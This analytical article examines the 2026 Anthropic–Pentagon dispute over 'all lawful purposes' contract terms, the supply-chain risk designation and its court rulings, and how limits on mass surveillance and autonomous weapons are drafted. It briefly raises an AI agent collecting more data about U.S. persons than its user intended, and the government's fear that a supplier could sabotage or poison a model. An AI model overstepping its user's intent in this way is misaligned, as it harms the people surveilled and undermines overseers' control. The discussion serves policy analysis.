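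If one developer refuses to supply a use, the government can go to another or download an open-weight model, so the refusal does not amount to a prohibition. This argument is weaker for frontier models, because only a few companies make them and an agency may have no equal substitute. The objection that nobody voted on a developer's restrictions applies equally when the developer loosens them, as OpenAI did when it deleted its military ban and Google did when it dropped its promises about weapons and surveillance.

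The objection is most persuasive where a legislature has examined a use and allowed it under conditions, as the EU did with real-time face recognition by police. A company that refuses to supply its system for that use is substituting its own judgement for the legislature's. Where the law doesn't address a use, the supplier's terms may be the only limit on it from outside the agency.

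## The Pentagon's demand to use Claude for "all lawful purposes"

In January 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began requiring AI suppliers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop the limits in its terms on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The government then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since reached opposite rulings on that label.

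### The contract before the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

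By January 2026 the usage policy for this work was much looser than the public one. It allowed analyzing foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Software in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built the two limits into Claude itself. Both accounts may be partly right, because a company can train a model to be reluctant about certain tasks and still be unable to tell whether a customer has overcome that reluctance.

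### The demand and the deadline

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

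Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had been exchanging emails and draft clauses since December. Michael called Anthropic's limits "just not workable", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Amodei objected that US law permits domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

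Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

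At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

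### Two designations and two courts

Congress created the supply-chain label in 2010 because it feared attacks through imported technology. It defined the risk as the possibility that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. In a brief, Anthropic (2026) explained that Hegseth had made two designations under separate statutes, each reviewed by a different court. The company sued in both courts on 9 March.

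| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | A designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | A designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| First ruling | Blocked all three on 26 March | Refused to pause the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one, 25 September |
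| Main reason | The government was punishing criticism | Weighing the risks of new technology is the secretary's job |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it lacked the access to do this, and the government did not rebut it. The government then argued that Anthropic might instead "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss a fault.

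Michael had also written that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government said it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin disagreed because the Pentagon had cleared and praised the company during the two years those limits were in place. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair process. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose suppliers that accept its terms instead of buying Claude.

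The appeals court gave the Pentagon much more latitude. When it refused to pause the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The same two formed the majority in September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. They found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses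 D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

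The two rulings differ less in practice than they appear to. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain. Lin ruled against the wider measures, which affected civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business. Some agencies had meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying its new model, Mythos.

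Both courts examined how the government treated a supplier that refused its demand, and neither had to decide which uses of Claude are lawful or what the two disputed limits cover.

### What "all lawful purposes" leaves open

"All lawful purposes" is less specific than a capability requirement such as "identify persons from images", which at least names a task. It leaves every part of the use description for the law to settle.

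Some of that law comes from the Constitution and Congress, but some consists of rules that a department writes for itself. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own directive on face recognition about four months before its agents began scanning people in the street. A supplier that had agreed to "all lawful purposes" would have had no say in such a change, and its contract would have permitted more uses without being amended. Conversely, if Congress banned a use, the Pentagon would immediately lose permission for it under every such contract.

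The Pentagon's own lawyers initially decide what is lawful. A court can correct them only if someone sues and can show an injury, which Illinois and Chicago failed to do over immigration enforcement. People whose data an analyst examines on a classified network will probably never know that they have grounds to sue.

The Pentagon still has practical reasons to want the clause. It buys models from several companies, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, officers would have to check which models they could use for each job. One standard for all suppliers is simpler, and military lawyers already know it.

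### "Fully autonomous"

Anthropic's limits were narrower than the Pentagon's clause but also imprecise. The contract prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare". In his public statement, Amodei called the excluded use "fully autonomous weapons", which "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically. He accepted partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital, but that current models were not reliable enough.

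Suppose an officer approves attacks on one type of vehicle within an area of ten square kilometres in the morning, and drones find and attack such vehicles until nightfall. The Pentagon could say that a person was in the loop because the officer set the limits. Anthropic could say that no person chose any of the individual targets. The word "entirely" supports the Pentagon's reading, while the rest of the definition supports Anthropic's.

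Missile defence is an even harder case, and discussing it helped sour the negotiations. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that Michael was outraged in early December by Amodei's answer to a hypothetical question about hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that the two sides later gave "starkly different accounts" of a discussion about a nuclear attack.

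An interceptor that picks out and destroys an incoming missile within seconds fits Amodei's public definition of a fully autonomous weapon. But it kills nobody, so it may fall outside the contract's phrase "lethal autonomous warfare". Exempting defensive weapons could have resolved the ambiguity, but Michael ruled that out in an email quoted by The Next Web, writing that the Pentagon sees "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons.

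The uncertainty hurt Anthropic in another way. Michael said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had told the Pentagon on 4 December that it would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. He called this a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Anthropic said in a statement after the designation that its exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

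Both sides have a point. A fixed prohibition doesn't involve the supplier in an operation, but an offer to grant exceptions does, because the supplier has to answer each request. OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions work well for a project planned months ahead but would be useless during a missile attack. Nobody would have needed to call for permission if the contract had stated which defensive systems were allowed.

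### "Mass surveillance"

The limit on surveillance is also worded in two ways. The contract prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans", while Amodei's statement refers to "mass domestic surveillance". The contract's wording covers an American living in Berlin but perhaps not a foreign student in Ohio, while Amodei's covers the student but perhaps not the American.

Under both versions, whether a borderline use is allowed depends on the meaning of "mass". As Amodei points out in his statement, US agencies can buy records of people's movements from commercial sources without a warrant. In a hypothetical case, a data broker sells the Pentagon a year of phone locations for the 60,000 residents of a county with a military base. An analyst asks Claude to find every phone that stopped near the base's fence at least three times and to work out where its owner sleeps. Claude returns 40 phones, each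 with a probable home address.

| Wording | Is the analysis allowed? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful uses" | Yes, if buying and analysing the data is legal | The law, as the Pentagon's lawyers read it |
| No "mass surveillance of Americans" | Unclear | Whether "mass" refers to the 60,000 people searched or the 40 found |
| No bulk acquisition and analysis of data | Probably not | What counts as "bulk" |
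| No "unauthorized or unconstrained" surveillance, as in OpenAI's principles | Probably yes | Whether someone authorised the analysis and set limits on it |

Under the second wording, the parties could disagree as the Delhi Police and their critics did, with the Pentagon counting only the people it was looking for and Anthropic counting everyone scanned. The Pentagon could also argue that "surveillance" means watching people over time, and that this was a single search of old records. Anthropic could answer that the records cover a year.

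The third wording avoids most of this by naming the practice. According to Coinlive, Amodei wrote in an internal memo that late in the talks the Pentagon proposed deleting a clause on "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". If that is accurate, the Pentagon objected to the words that would have settled the case. But this is one negotiator's account, and the Pentagon may have wanted the clause removed because it was too broad. A ban on analysing bulk data could stop the Pentagon from searching its own personnel or supply records.

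Some of the answers depend on the analyst's purpose. Suppose the 40 phones belonged to people who had protested lawfully at the gate, and the analyst wanted them punished for it. OpenAI's definition would then exclude the search as retaliation, but a rule against "mass" surveillance might not. Such retaliation would probably be unlawful, so "all lawful uses" would exclude it on paper, but somebody outside the Pentagon would have to discover the motive.

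### OpenAI's agreement and the other suppliers

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. In his leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo, which he said he had written within a few hours of that day's announcements. The memo was a rival's angry first reaction, so it is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

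OpenAI's published principles for government work are better evidence of what the company means to exclude. They cover the same two concerns as Anthropic's limits, but in terms that the customer can satisfy more easily. An agency could authorise the county search with an order that set a few limits, and the officer who approved a vehicle type and an area in the morning could claim to have exercised "appropriate human judgment". OpenAI's wording is therefore closer to "all lawful purposes" than Anthropic's, though it still rules out some uses, such as retaliation, even if the law permits them.

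A technical safeguard would strengthen either company's limits only if it could recognise a forbidden use. A model asked to find phones near a fence receives a table of numbers and times. The table doesn't show whether the data came from a broker or a court order, or whether the phones belong to Americans, soldiers or a hostile intelligence service.

A clause that prohibited only deliberate surveillance would leave a different gap. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended", and the clause would not cover this because the user would not have meant to collect the extra information. Agents make this more likely, since they choose many of the intermediate steps themselves.

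Hegseth's January order applies to every AI contract, so other developers face the same clause. Some of their staff objected to the treatment of Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company. The Next Web reports that Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, held stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

### The Pentagon's case

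The Pentagon's main argument is that elected government, not a supplier, should set the limits, and OpenAI agrees. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Amodei agrees with the general principle and wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

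The argument is strongest where the military has come to depend on one product. Michael described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean (Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues that Lin's ruling gives too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when such a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

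Michael's memo gave the example of an Anthropic executive who asked another supplier about the use of Claude during active operations. Michael took this as questioning a use that the contract clearly permitted. Scientific American reports that Anthropic disputed this reading. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to the use, and Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it, though a commander might still worry that the company would object during the next operation.

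However, this argument is a better reason to change suppliers than to punish one. The Pentagon could decline a contract if it could not accept a condition, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. The need for a dependable supplier also does not explain why the Pentagon wanted every AI contract to allow every lawful use, including contracts for tasks unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

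### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. Its objection on weapons was mainly technical and would disappear if models became reliable enough, although Amodei also wanted proper oversight. He wrote to Michael that the proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. Lawmakers wrote the existing rules when it took many people to follow one person's movements, purchases and friendships through scattered records. The work required limited surveillance, so lawmakers did not need to write that limit into a statute. AI can now combine such records for a whole population automatically. Buying the data was a minor intrusion when nobody could read it all, but it is now a serious one, even though the law has not changed.

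Two civil liberties groups supported this argument in a brief on how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and what AI adds to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026). The county example also supports the argument, because an analyst without software could have checked a few suspicious phones but not a year of movements by 60,000 people.

Anthropic's own exclusion also has a gap. It allows lawful foreign intelligence work, but Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that language models are eroding the rules meant to protect Americans in that work. An agency could search foreign intelligence for an American's messages and describe the search as foreign intelligence work, and the contract did not specify how such a search would be classified.

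### Why critics want legislation

Even a perfectly worded limit in a supplier's contract would have serious weaknesses. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon kept to its terms, so it depended on the Pentagon to report its own breaches. The 60,000 residents were not parties to the contract and would normally have no right to enforce it. The Pentagon could also turn to another supplier, and it had one within hours when Anthropic refused its demand.

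"All lawful purposes" is also a poor substitute for legislation. It leaves Congress to decide which uses to allow, and Congress has not acted on purchases of location data. Amodei's statement mentions opposition from both parties to these purchases, but they remain legal. The phrase therefore lets the military use AI to analyse the movements of a county's residents, although no legislator voted to allow it.

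A statute could be more specific than either side's wording. Congress could require a warrant before any agency uses software to search bought location data about people in the United States, with an exception for emergencies that are reported to a court afterwards. This rule would apply whichever company supplied the model. For weapons, Congress could state which decisions an officer must make personally and which defensive systems are exempt. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) discusses possible issues for Congress arising from the dispute.

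Legislation is slow, though, and Congress may word it as loosely as any contract. Models are also improving so fast that a rule based on this year's failures could soon be out of date. There is therefore a case for suppliers' limits in the meantime, provided that nobody mistakes them for a settled public decision. If Congress did ban some uses of AI, the Pentagon would not have to renegotiate its contracts, because "all lawful purposes" would exclude those uses once the law took effect.
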